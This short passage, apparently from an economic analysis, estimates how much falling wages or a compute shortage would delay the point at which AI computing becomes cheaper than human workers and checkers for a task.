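Even a large fall in wages would barely delay the crossover for one task while computing is getting cheaper quickly. If the worker's and the checker's pay both fell by 9%, the crossover would come about three weeks later with computing costs falling by a factor of 4.6 a year, and about two months later with a factor of 1.7. A shortage that kept the price of computing at three times its cost would delay the crossover by almost nine months at the faster rate and about two years at the slower one.
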